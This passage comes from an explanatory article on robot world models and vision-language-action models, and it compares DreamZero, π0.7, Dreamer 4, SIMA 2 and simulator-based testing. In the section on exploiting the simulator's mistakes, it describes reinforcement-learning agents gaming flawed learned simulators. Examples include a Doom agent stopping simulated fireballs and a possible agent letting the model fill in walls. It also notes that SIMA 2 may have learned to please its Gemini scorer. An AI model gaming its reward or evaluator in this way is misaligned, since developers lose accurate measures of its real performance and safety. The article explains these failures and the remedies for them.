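$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right],$$

where $o_{t-T:t}$ stands for the recent observations, $C_t$ for the instruction and any other context, and $a_{t:t+H}$ for a short run, or chunk, of upcoming actions. The formula rewards the network for matching the recorded actions. It has no term for what happens to the cup afterwards, so a VLA learns about consequences only as far as they help it predict the next movement.

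### Gemini Robotics 2 and π0.7

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that can control a whole humanoid robot, including five-fingered hands that tie knots and seal plastic bags. A separate "embodied reasoning" model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes in the request and a video feed, divides the job into steps, passes each step to the VLA and checks whether the step is complete. Some of these jobs last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

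Checking a robot's progress through a task is difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model placed video frames in the correct one of five stages, from just begun to nearly done, 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and competing models scored lower than Gemini. The model was better at finding the frame in which a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot pouring 50 ml a second would pour 48 ml too much if it stopped 0.96 seconds late.

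Parada's announcement gives no success rates for unfamiliar objects, places or tasks. The demonstrations therefore show that the robots can handle them, but not how often they succeed.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, published the robot-control model π0.7 in April 2026. The model combines a four-billion-parameter vision-language model with a smaller "action expert" that generates continuous motion. Its main novelty is how it uses flawed data. Ordinary training on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations produces a mediocre average, so the company labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is running, its prompt specifies fast, high-quality behaviour.

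Researchers tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed most of the instructions and did much better than the company's two previous models. It also handled unusual wording better, such as a request for the object someone would use to eat soup. For a new task, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person first coached the robot through the steps. The researchers could then use the coaching to train a higher-level policy to issue the instructions itself.

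However, π0.7 builds on more than a language model. A second network, which started as an image generator, can draw what the robot's cameras should show at the end of the next step. The picture shows details that an instruction like "Open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how to hold the handle. These pictures were critical to the robot's success in a test where it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although all its demonstrations went the other way. Physical Intelligence thus added a simple world model to its VLA, and it helped most where the demonstrations were misleading.

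Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has reported that its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to it (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if they finished the whole task. The success rate is impressive for unfamiliar homes, but few people would keep a robot that failed 44% of the time.

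Businesses still train robots for each job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), who upload their own demonstrations, fine-tune the model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer spent four days repeating these steps to get a robot to smooth the edges of spacers.

### DreamZero generates the video and the movements

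Nvidia's DreamZero belongs to the other family. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, and trained it to produce a robot's actions alongside the video. If $o^+$ and $a^+$ stand for the next 1.6 seconds of images and actions, the joint prediction splits into two factors:

$$p(o^+, a^+ \mid h, g) = p(o^+ \mid h, g)\; p(a^+ \mid h, o^+)$$

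The left factor predicts a video of the task from the history $h$ and the instruction $g$. The right factor, an inverse dynamics model, infers the movements that would produce that video. As Zhu explains, policies, forward models and inverse models are all parts of one joint distribution over actions and observations.

DreamZero predicts video without depending on a proposed action, like the passive predictor that couldn't help choose between a gentle and a hard push. But DreamZero is also given an instruction, and it trained on data from people competently steering a robot towards a goal, so its prediction of what usually happens next is also roughly what the robot should do.

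The robot repeats the following steps:

1. The network receives the recent camera images, the joint positions and the instruction.
2. Starting from noise, it generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and 48 matching commands.
3. The robot carries out the commands while the network works on its next prediction.
4. Real camera images replace the generated ones in the network's memory.

Drift matters much less here than in Genie because of the last step. An invented detail can spoil one prediction, but the next one starts from what the cameras recorded. The memory covers only 6.6 seconds, so a long job still needs a separate planner.

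The first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to generate each chunk, far too slow for a robot that has to react. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions a second, with two of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Part of the saving came from generating each chunk in one step instead of four, which lowered the score on a table-clearing task from 83% to 74%. VLAs can make more than 20 predictions a second on a consumer graphics card. A cup falls from a table in 0.39 seconds, which gives DreamZero time for two predictions. DreamZero generates one plan and follows it, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC compares hundreds of candidates.

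### Head-to-head results

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6. All the trials took place in unfamiliar surroundings and with unfamiliar objects. The new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces on a two-armed AgiBot robot and, on a Franka arm, tasks whose verbs were missing from the training data. Task progress gives credit for partly finished work.

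| Test | Best VLA | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, AgiBot, progress | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| New tasks, AgiBot, progress | 16.3% | 39.5% |
| New tasks, Franka, progress | 33% | 49% |
| New tasks, Franka, complete success | 12.5% | 22.5% |

DreamZero's weakest result is in the last row, where each model had 40 trials and DreamZero finished nine, GR00T five and π0.5 three. Gaps that small could be chance. The AgiBot results are more convincing because each row has 80 trials and DreamZero leads by more than two to one.

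For the AgiBot tests, Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and the VLAs with the same robot data, batch size and number of steps. The VLAs in the table had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of hours of data from other robots. Versions without that earlier training made almost no progress. But DreamZero is a larger network, so each training step took more computation. The researchers therefore built VLAs of equal size and tested them on easy pick-and-place tasks. The 14-billion-parameter VLA scored 0%, compared with 50% for DreamZero. A five-billion-parameter DreamZero scored 21%.

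The VLAs' score of zero on easy tasks suggests that the training data suited DreamZero better. The data covered varied activities, seldom repeated, while VLA developers usually record many repetitions of each task. When Ye and colleagues trained the models further on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks, the better VLAs roughly matched DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables, and fell behind only at packing fruit. DreamZero's advantage is therefore clearest for new tasks and varied data. The experiment also didn't equalize the models' earlier training on internet data, so it compares two available starting points rather than equal amounts of text and video.

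Another comparison favours the VLA. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects results from LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks in which testers change one aspect of the scene at a time. The world-action model in the paper's table is LingBot-VA.

| What changed | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 94.6% | 53.1% |
| Camera | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Sensor | 89.7% | 64.4% |
| Lighting | 96.9% | 82.3% |
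| Objects | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| Robot | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Instruction | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Overall | 85.7% | 69.5% |

These scores come from other papers, which didn't match the models' data or computing power. Still, a 41-point gap on backgrounds is hard to dismiss, and it fits the earlier finding that video and latent models can depend too much on colour. The older VLA π0 scored 53.6% overall, so results vary widely within a family as well as between the two families.

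*Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares how publicly available models of both kinds behave in simulation. The world-action models often moved the target object closer to where it belonged and disturbed other objects less. Their internal features were also more closely related to the future. The models compared differ in many ways, so the study can't establish that predicting the future caused the better behaviour.

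*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tests the cause more directly by adding future prediction to VLAs. These models consistently did better than versions trained only to predict actions. Predicting abstract visual features helped most in unfamiliar conditions, which gives some support to LeCun's view, but predicting a compressed version of the image also helped. No design was best for every task. So a robot can benefit from learning to predict what happens next even if its developers start from a language model.

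### What each starting point contributes

Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks. RT-2 could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it had learned who she is from internet data and how to move objects from robot data. A VLA can't untie a shoelace if its robot data never included that skill, however much text about shoelaces it has trained on. A video generator, by contrast, has trained on footage of hands pulling laces, which shows the order and timing of the movements.

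Most of DreamZero's failures came from mistakes in the generated video, and the robot then carried out the mistaken plan accurately. The VLAs failed in a more repetitive way. They often reached for the nearest object and tried to grasp it, whatever the instruction, because picking things up dominated their training.

The LIBERO-Plus results do not fully fit the division between language and motion, since the video-based model scored slightly higher when the instruction changed. Video generators train on captions, so they learn some language too, while π0.7 trained partly on videos of people. Designers are also joining the two kinds of model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes UniWAM, which combines a video generator and an action predictor with a reasoning module. A world model can also stay separate and choose among the actions that a VLA proposes. In *The Planning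 Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), this raised success from 65% to 77% but hardly helped with new objects or motions.

### Scarce robot data and plentiful human video

Language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable store of robot data existed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. One person recording 2,000 hours a year would need more than 50 years to collect that much.

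Varied data can make up for some of the shortage. DreamZero trained on only about 500 hours of data, but the data came from 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. When Ye and colleagues instead trained it on the same number of hours of repetitive demonstrations, its score on easy tasks fell from 50% to 33%.

The larger hope is to train robots on video of people, which exists in enormous quantities but contains no robot commands and shows hands that don't move like grippers. A world-action model can learn from this video by predicting only the images. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of first-person video of people doing nine tasks missing from the robot data, DreamZero's progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from another robot raised it to 55.4%. The uncertainty on each figure is around 10 percentage points, so these gains are promising but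 not conclusive.

Later world-action models use far more of this material. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its August model, DYNA-2, on over a million hours of first-person human video, about 170 years of waking life. It also says the model follows the first true scaling law in robotics, meaning that performance improves predictably with more data. This claim comes from the company's own press release, and the amount of video doesn't indicate how often the robot succeeds. Runway, better known for video generators, released the open-weight Praxis-1 in the autumn. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) reports that the model learned mainly from third-person video.

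Robots built on either kind of model can benefit from human data. Figure's robot completed 56% of the home trials with its dataset of human behaviour and 9% without it. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that VLAs also become able to transfer skills from human video to robots as they scale. Developers of either kind of robot can also use video models to generate synthetic robot experience or to test a policy before it runs on a real machine.

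### Moving to a new body

A demonstration recorded on one robot may not suit another with longer arms or a different gripper. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts on UR5e arms even though the company had recorded laundry folding mostly on small two-armed robots and never on the UR5e, whose arms are longer and heavier. The human operators had usually tilted the small robot's gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 used a vertical grasp that suited the larger arms better.

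Ai and colleagues compared the model with ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with that robot. The model matched their first attempts. It did better when given generated pictures of the next step, so the world model also contributed to this success.

DreamZero adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of recordings (55 episodes) and could then pick up and place objects that did not appear in them, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The original and new robots both had two arms with simple grippers, which made the adaptation easier. Google DeepMind reports that its on-device VLA adapts to new two-armed robots in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The tests differ too much to rank the two models, but both suggest that developers no longer need to build a new model for each new robot.

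### Force and touch

An objection applies to both families, because neither text nor video records how hard a hand presses. Suppose a gripper holds an opaque cup between two fingers, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. To lift a cup of mass $m$, each finger has to press with a force of at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2 \times 0.5} = mg.$$

Lifting an empty 300-gram cup takes 2.9 newtons of force. Lifting it with 250 ml of tea inside takes 5.4 newtons, although the cup looks the same from outside.

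Current robots can do a surprising amount without a sense of touch. π0.7 takes only camera images, joint positions and the prompt as input, yet it can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold boxes. One reason is probably the simple controller in the robot's joints, which pushes harder the further a joint is from its commanded position. If the gripper closes on a rigid cup 8 cm wide, a command to close to 6 cm squeezes about twice as hard as a command to close to 7 cm. A robot can therefore learn how hard to grip without measuring the force directly. But it has to learn this from robot data, because the internet has no record of which command suits which cup.

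This may be one reason delicate work remains difficult. Ye and colleagues say DreamZero struggles with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. They mention touch and force as signals that future world-action models could predict alongside video or instead of it.

### Watching and acting

Some biologists and cognitive scientists think more video, or even more sensors, won't be enough unless the machine also acts. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have the order of learning backwards. Animals first learn what their own movements do, and in humans language then builds on that knowledge. VLAs start with language and attach vision and movement to it. If someone asks for a cup and adds that it is fragile, a person understands the warning through years of holding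 and dropping things.

The evidence comes from nervous systems of very different sizes. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and most of their activity relates to sequences of the worm's own movements, even when researchers hold it still. In rats, certain brain cells track the animal's location. This system is partly in place before the animal explores, and movement then calibrates it to the world. The same system responds when a rat adjusts the pitch of a sound, which suggests that brains reuse circuits for moving through space to handle more abstract things.

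A classic 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein separated watching from acting more directly. They reared kittens in the dark except for sessions in pairs, when one kitten walked around in a harness and its movements carried the other in a small basket, so that both had much the same view. The kittens that walked learned to judge depth and to put out a paw as a surface came near. The carried kittens didn't, but they caught up after about two days of moving freely. Developers hope for roughly the same quick catch-up when they train a model on internet video and then add a few hours on a robot.

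The biological argument explains how animals learn, but it doesn't prove that machines must learn in the same order. π0.7 started with language and can still fold a shirt with unfamiliar robot arms. Pezzulo and colleagues' more useful criticism is that robots mostly learn from data that somebody else chose. This criticism applies to DreamZero as well as most VLAs, because a person chose every movement in a teleoperated demonstration.

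π0.7 is a partial exception, because its training data included robots' own attempts, failures among them. When Ai and colleagues left out the attempts recorded during earlier tests, the model did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Some of those attempts came from specialist policies that had already improved through reinforcement learning, so π0.7 may have gained as much from copying better robots as from the record of its predecessors' mistakes.

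## Does simulating ahead help an agent learn and choose?

Most robots learn from demonstrations that people choose, because a half-trained robot learning by trial and error is slow and breaks things. A simulator could remove that obstacle. An agent could practise in it, developers could use it to test the agent, or the agent could consult it just before acting. So far, the evidence is strongest for testing and weakest for consulting the simulator before acting.

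### How small errors add up

A world model that predicts many steps ahead builds each prediction on its own earlier ones, so mistakes carry forward. If each step is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that a rollout of $n$ steps contains no error is $p^n$. With 99% accuracy and 100 steps, that is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
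|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If errors are ten times rarer, a rollout can be about ten times as long. But at 20 steps per second, even 1,000 steps cover only 50 seconds.

Real errors aren't independent. After one mistake, the model continues from a scene that may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. But many errors are harmless. For example, the wrong shade of tablecloth doesn't affect whether a cup falls. The 37% figure therefore illustrates how quickly reliability can fall, but it isn't a forecast for any particular system.

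The simplest remedy is to predict only a short way ahead. An agent with a 100-step task can simulate ten steps, act, look at the real result and simulate the next ten. This limits how far a mistake can spread. In one long rollout, an error at step 15 can spoil the remaining 85 steps, but with replanning it can spoil only the steps up to 20, because the next forecast starts from what the camera recorded. Replanning doesn't make a perfect run of predictions more likely. Each ten-step forecast is right about 90% of the time, and the chance that all ten are right is still about 37%. It also can't undo damage that has already happened, such as a broken cup.

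Short forecasts also leave out rewards that come later, so the agent needs some other way to judge whether it is heading towards them.

### Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested learning through simulated practice with Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft without playing the actual game during training. Its goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions because the player first has to make a series of better tools. Dreamer 4 had only 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, with their actions attached. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had already found diamonds, but it learned from 100 million steps of live play, which is more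 practice than most robots could do.

The training has three stages:

1. A world model with two billion parameters learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers add a policy, which learns to imitate the players, and a reward model, which learns to recognise when a task has succeeded.
3. The policy practises inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings, the world model generates what follows, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to the predicted rewards.

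Another part of the network, the value head, estimates the rewards that would come after a rollout ends, giving less weight to distant ones. A reward $n$ steps away counts for $0.997^n$ of its full value, which is about half after 231 steps, or 11.5 seconds of play. A diamond 20 minutes away would count for almost nothing. This helps explain why the researchers trained the agent on 20 smaller tasks and used a fixed series of prompts to guide it from one to the next. People supplied the long-range plan, as they did for the robot arm in the V-JEPA 2 experiments.

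The researchers then ran Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. That is poor by human standards, but no earlier agent trained only on recordings had found any diamonds. VPT, an OpenAI agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube gameplay, rarely got further than making sticks.

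The most relevant comparison is with a vision-language-action model that Hafner and colleagues built from Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, and trained on the same players' recordings. That model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4 did better for two reasons. Its policy beat the Gemma policy even before practicing in simulation, so learning to predict the video had already produced useful features. Practice then raised the success rate further, most for the hardest items, and made the agent faster.

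This comparison doesn't settle whether video is generally a better starting point than language, because Dreamer 4's world model had trained on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings, while the researchers fine-tuned Gemma only on the parts in which a player completed one of the tasks. Gemma's earlier training covered general text and images.

Dreamer 4 also strengthens the case for learning from unlabelled video. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video had actions attached, the world model achieved 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. In another test, the researchers supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model still responded fairly well to actions in two other regions, which look very different and appeared only in unlabelled video.

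The agent's gains in the simulated game carried over to the real one, but Hafner and colleagues didn't test it in any other game. They also trained a similar world model on recordings of robots. People could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects or flip a bowl, but the researchers didn't train a robot policy in that model.

### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

An agent chooses actions because their predicted results are good, so it tends to find the cases in which the predictions are too good. Suppose a planner compares 50 ways of pushing a cup, all of which would really knock it off the table. The simulator is right about 98% of them and wrongly predicts in the other 2% that the cup will stay. The chance that at least one push looks safe is

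$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64,$$

and the planner will pick that push. With 500 candidates, it is almost certain to find one. A developer who checked the simulator on random pushes would measure an error rate of 2%, yet every push the planner chose for looking safe would be a mistake.

Reinforcement learning can find and exploit errors in a learned simulation, because the agent repeats and refines whatever earned a reward. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of the game Doom. In the least random copy, it survived for 2,086 steps out of 2,100, but in the real game it lasted only 193, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. It had found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When the researchers made the simulation more random, the agent survived for only 918 steps there but 1,092 in the real game.

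Newer simulators have faults that an agent could exploit in the same way. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside several learned versions of Minecraft. In one of these, Oasis, the player placed a few blocks and the model filled in a large structure that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building walls could learn to place three blocks and let the model add the rest. The player completed five tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4's world model.

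Dreamer 4's design limits such exploitation in several ways. The world model trains on ordinary stretches of play as well as successes, because otherwise it would predict success too often. Like Genie 3 in the SIMA trials, it also has no access to the agent's goal. Finally, the training objective penalises the policy for straying too far from what human players do:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

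$D^+$ contains the simulated moments that turned out at least as well as the value head had estimated, and $D^-$ the ones that turned out worse. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so it makes the actions in $D^+$ more likely and those in $D^-$ less likely. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.3. The last term measures the distance between the policy $\pi$ and a frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, that imitates the recorded players. Tricks that work only in the simulator are usually things no player would do, so this term discourages them, but it also discourages good strategies that no player has tried.

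### SIMA 2 practises in Genie 3

Dreamer 4's world model covers one game, but Google DeepMind hopes an agent could practise in any world that Genie can generate. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports a first attempt. The agent is a small Gemini model that the team trained further, first on recordings of people playing 3D games and then by reinforcement learning. It takes the screen image as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements as text.

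The extra training was essential. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at the team's game tasks 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA and came close to that of human players. So a model trained mainly on text and images can apply much of what it has learned to a 3D world, but only after a lot of practice at acting. The practice also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the Gemini model it came from, by 8% on a coding benchmark, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on difficult science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, but the drop on the science questions seems more than minor.

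To let SIMA 2 improve without human demonstrations, the team added two more Gemini models. One proposes tasks that look achievable from the current scene. The other scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts. The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent passed fewer than a quarter at first and all of them by the end. Its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

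For the Genie 3 experiment, the team fixed the tasks in advance and divided the generated worlds into urban scenes for practice and natural scenes for testing. SIMA 2 practised tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team then tested it on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

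This is evidence that practice in some generated worlds helps in others that look quite different. But Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds, so any quirks of the simulator were also in the test. A Gemini model also supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what that model rates highly. The team had calibrated the scoring against human preferences, but only on a small set of videos. A stronger test would let the agent practise in Genie and then measure its success in an ordinary game, where software can check whether it reached the mushroom.

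The tasks also mostly involved navigation. Hafner and colleagues note that, apart from camera movement, Genie 3 gives an agent only one general "interact" button.

### Testing robots in generated video

A simulator doesn't have to be as good for testing as for training, because an agent being tested can't adapt to the simulator's faults. Simulated testing is also valuable in itself, since a company with eight versions of a robot policy may otherwise need hundreds of trials on real hardware to learn which is best.

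In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to test robot policies in simulation. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would show, given a starting picture and a series of robot poses. The robot policy uses these generated views to choose its next movements, and Veo generates the result. People then judge from the video whether the robot succeeded.

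The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They checked the simulations against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently lower.

An invented example shows how both can be true:

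| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 55% | 35% |

The simulated rates are 20 to 30 points too low, but they correctly rank A first. The only ranking error is that B and C are swapped, and their real rates differ by only five points. To measure such errors, the researchers take each policy's largest real gap from any policy it is ranked in the wrong order with, then average these gaps. Here the gaps are 0, 5 and 5 points, so the average is 3.3 points, or 0.033 on the researchers' scale, where zero means a perfect ranking.

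They then used an image editor to change the scenes, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The ranking error was 0.06, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.86, though the correlation is based on only a handful of conditions. The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

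The videos also showed why a policy failed. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. When the team searched for dangerous behaviour, the simulated robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and the simulator made errors with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. An occasional error like this has little effect on the ranking of policies if it affects them all about equally. But a policy trained in the simulator could learn to make such objects appear, and the ranking would no longer be reliable.

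A simulator only has to rank policies correctly to be useful for choosing between them. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) similarly concludes from several studies that consistent rankings and reliable decisions are better criteria for a simulator than accurate pixels. But deciding whether a robot is safe to put in someone's home depends on its actual failure rate, and measuring that still requires real trials.

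### The Waymo World Model

Simulated tests are especially useful for self-driving cars, because the events that matter most are rare and dangerous. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3. It generates camera images and matching data for lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. A simulation can begin with a recording of a real event and continue with generated data. In one example, Waymo's software avoids an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

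Waymo starts from Genie 3 because its own cars have never encountered many of the events it wants to simulate. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company credits Genie 3's training on a huge and varied set of videos for its ability to generate such scenes, including tornadoes and elephants.

It is harder to say how much this improves the driving. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the simulator to help it expand to more markets, but that is the company's own forecast. Comparing the same driving software with and without the simulated training, on the same roads, would provide evidence.

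The simulator is also hardest to check in rare situations, where it is most useful. Waymo has plenty of recordings of ordinary braking to compare with generated braking, but hardly any recordings of elephants. Recordings of near misses offer a partial check. Engineers could give the simulator all but the last few seconds of a recording, along with the car's real actions, and compare the ending it generates with the recorded one.

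### Consulting a simulator before each move

The third use is planning, which LeCun's group does with latent states. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether generated images and video could serve the same purpose. They combined many generators with a vision-language model of 72 billion parameters, which could also do the tasks by itself. There were four kinds of task, all in conventional simulators:

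- The agent identifies an object that is partly hidden or at an awkward angle, and can move around to see it better.
- It finds the place in a building where someone took a given photo.
- It explores a building to answer a question about it.
- It controls a robot arm that picks up and places objects.

| Task | Language model alone | With the best generator |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
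| Find the place in a photo | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer a question (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Control a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

These figures slightly overstate how much the generators help, because the right-hand column gives the best of many in each row. The two-point gain for the robot arm is four episodes out of 200, which could easily be chance. The gains are large for the first two tasks, where the generator mainly has to predict how a still scene looks from another viewpoint, but they almost disappear when objects have to move and touch. This fits the earlier evidence that video models are better at appearance than at forces.

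Weaker agents gained more. A robot policy that succeeded 24% of the time alone reached 44.7% with a generator, and a simple rule for finding the place in a photo went from 2.1% to 22.9%. Some of this improvement may come simply from comparing several plans, which the agents didn't do without a generator.

Zhang and colleagues found that controllability, meaning how well the generated view matched what the agent would see after the action, mattered more for success than how good the video looked. After further training on examples of actions and their results, Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, helped the agent identify 61% of objects. The much larger Wan2.1 reached 58% without such training. Raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 raised success with SVD from 53% to 61%. The agent had little opportunity to exploit the generator's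 errors because it ran so few simulations and observed the real scene again after each move.

Runway's Gen-4 is an exception to this pattern. This commercial generator takes only text instructions and had no extra training, yet it achieved the 64.8% in the table, so a good enough general model may need less adaptation. The main finding is unsurprising, since a planner benefits more from accurate predictions than from attractive ones. It is useful mainly because many benchmarks for video models still measure how attractive the video is.

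### Leaving the decision to the agent

In World-in-World, the researchers' program decided when to simulate and made the agent compare the results. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead told nine vision-language models that a simulator was available and let them choose at each step whether to try an action there or carry it out for real.

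For tasks that required actions, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. These tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Simulation should help a lot with puzzles like Sokoban, because a wrong push can make them unsolvable.

| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
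|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved, by amounts too small to mean much. GPT-5 gained more on particular tasks, with its success rate rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban. When the researchers required the agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task.

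For questions about pictures, the simulator was the video generator Wan2.1. Most models hardly used it, and GPT-5 never did. Accuracy was about the same with or without it.

Since the action tasks used a perfect simulator, better predictions couldn't have helped. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that acting well also takes exploration, a correct reward and a good search, so a failure isn't always the fault of the world model. Qian and colleagues found that some agents planned repeatedly without making progress, while others misread the result or sent the video generator a request so vague that its output misled them. The agents misused predictions in roughly 15% of cases. They also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, which makes it hard to discover a better one.

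The more times an agent called the simulator during a task, the less likely it was to succeed. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign of confusion. That is plausible, but hard tasks would also lead to more simulation and more failure.

Imperfect simulators helped in one study, while a perfect simulator didn't help in the other. The difference in procedure probably explains much of this. World-in-World made the agent compare several plans, whereas the compulsory simulation in the other study only made the agent try an action in the simulator before carrying it out. Qian and colleagues themselves recommend simulating several possibilities and choosing between them.

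The models in the study are also old. GPT-5 was the newest, and only it and its smaller version gained anything, so later models may well do better. In the robotics demonstration with the rubbish bin, Gemini 4 Argon built its own simulation and rehearsed in it before the robot moved.

### Training agents to look ahead

Qian and colleagues doubt that prompts alone can teach an agent when to simulate, so they propose reinforcement learning with the simulator as one of the agent's tools. Rewarding every use would make the agent simulate constantly, so they suggest penalizing repeated calls and rewarding each simulation by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty. In the cup example, simulating a hard push would earn a reward if the agent had been unsure whether the cup would fall, and nothing if it was already certain.

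Other researchers build the simulation into the agent's own reasoning. Zidan and colleagues describe two driving systems that do this, both of which predict latent states instead of pictures. LCDrive alternates between proposing an action and predicting its result, so it can compare possible futures before choosing a path. FutureX runs its world model only when the scene is complicated enough, so it can skip the simulation on an empty road and run it at a busy junction.

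## Would world models even out the jagged frontier?

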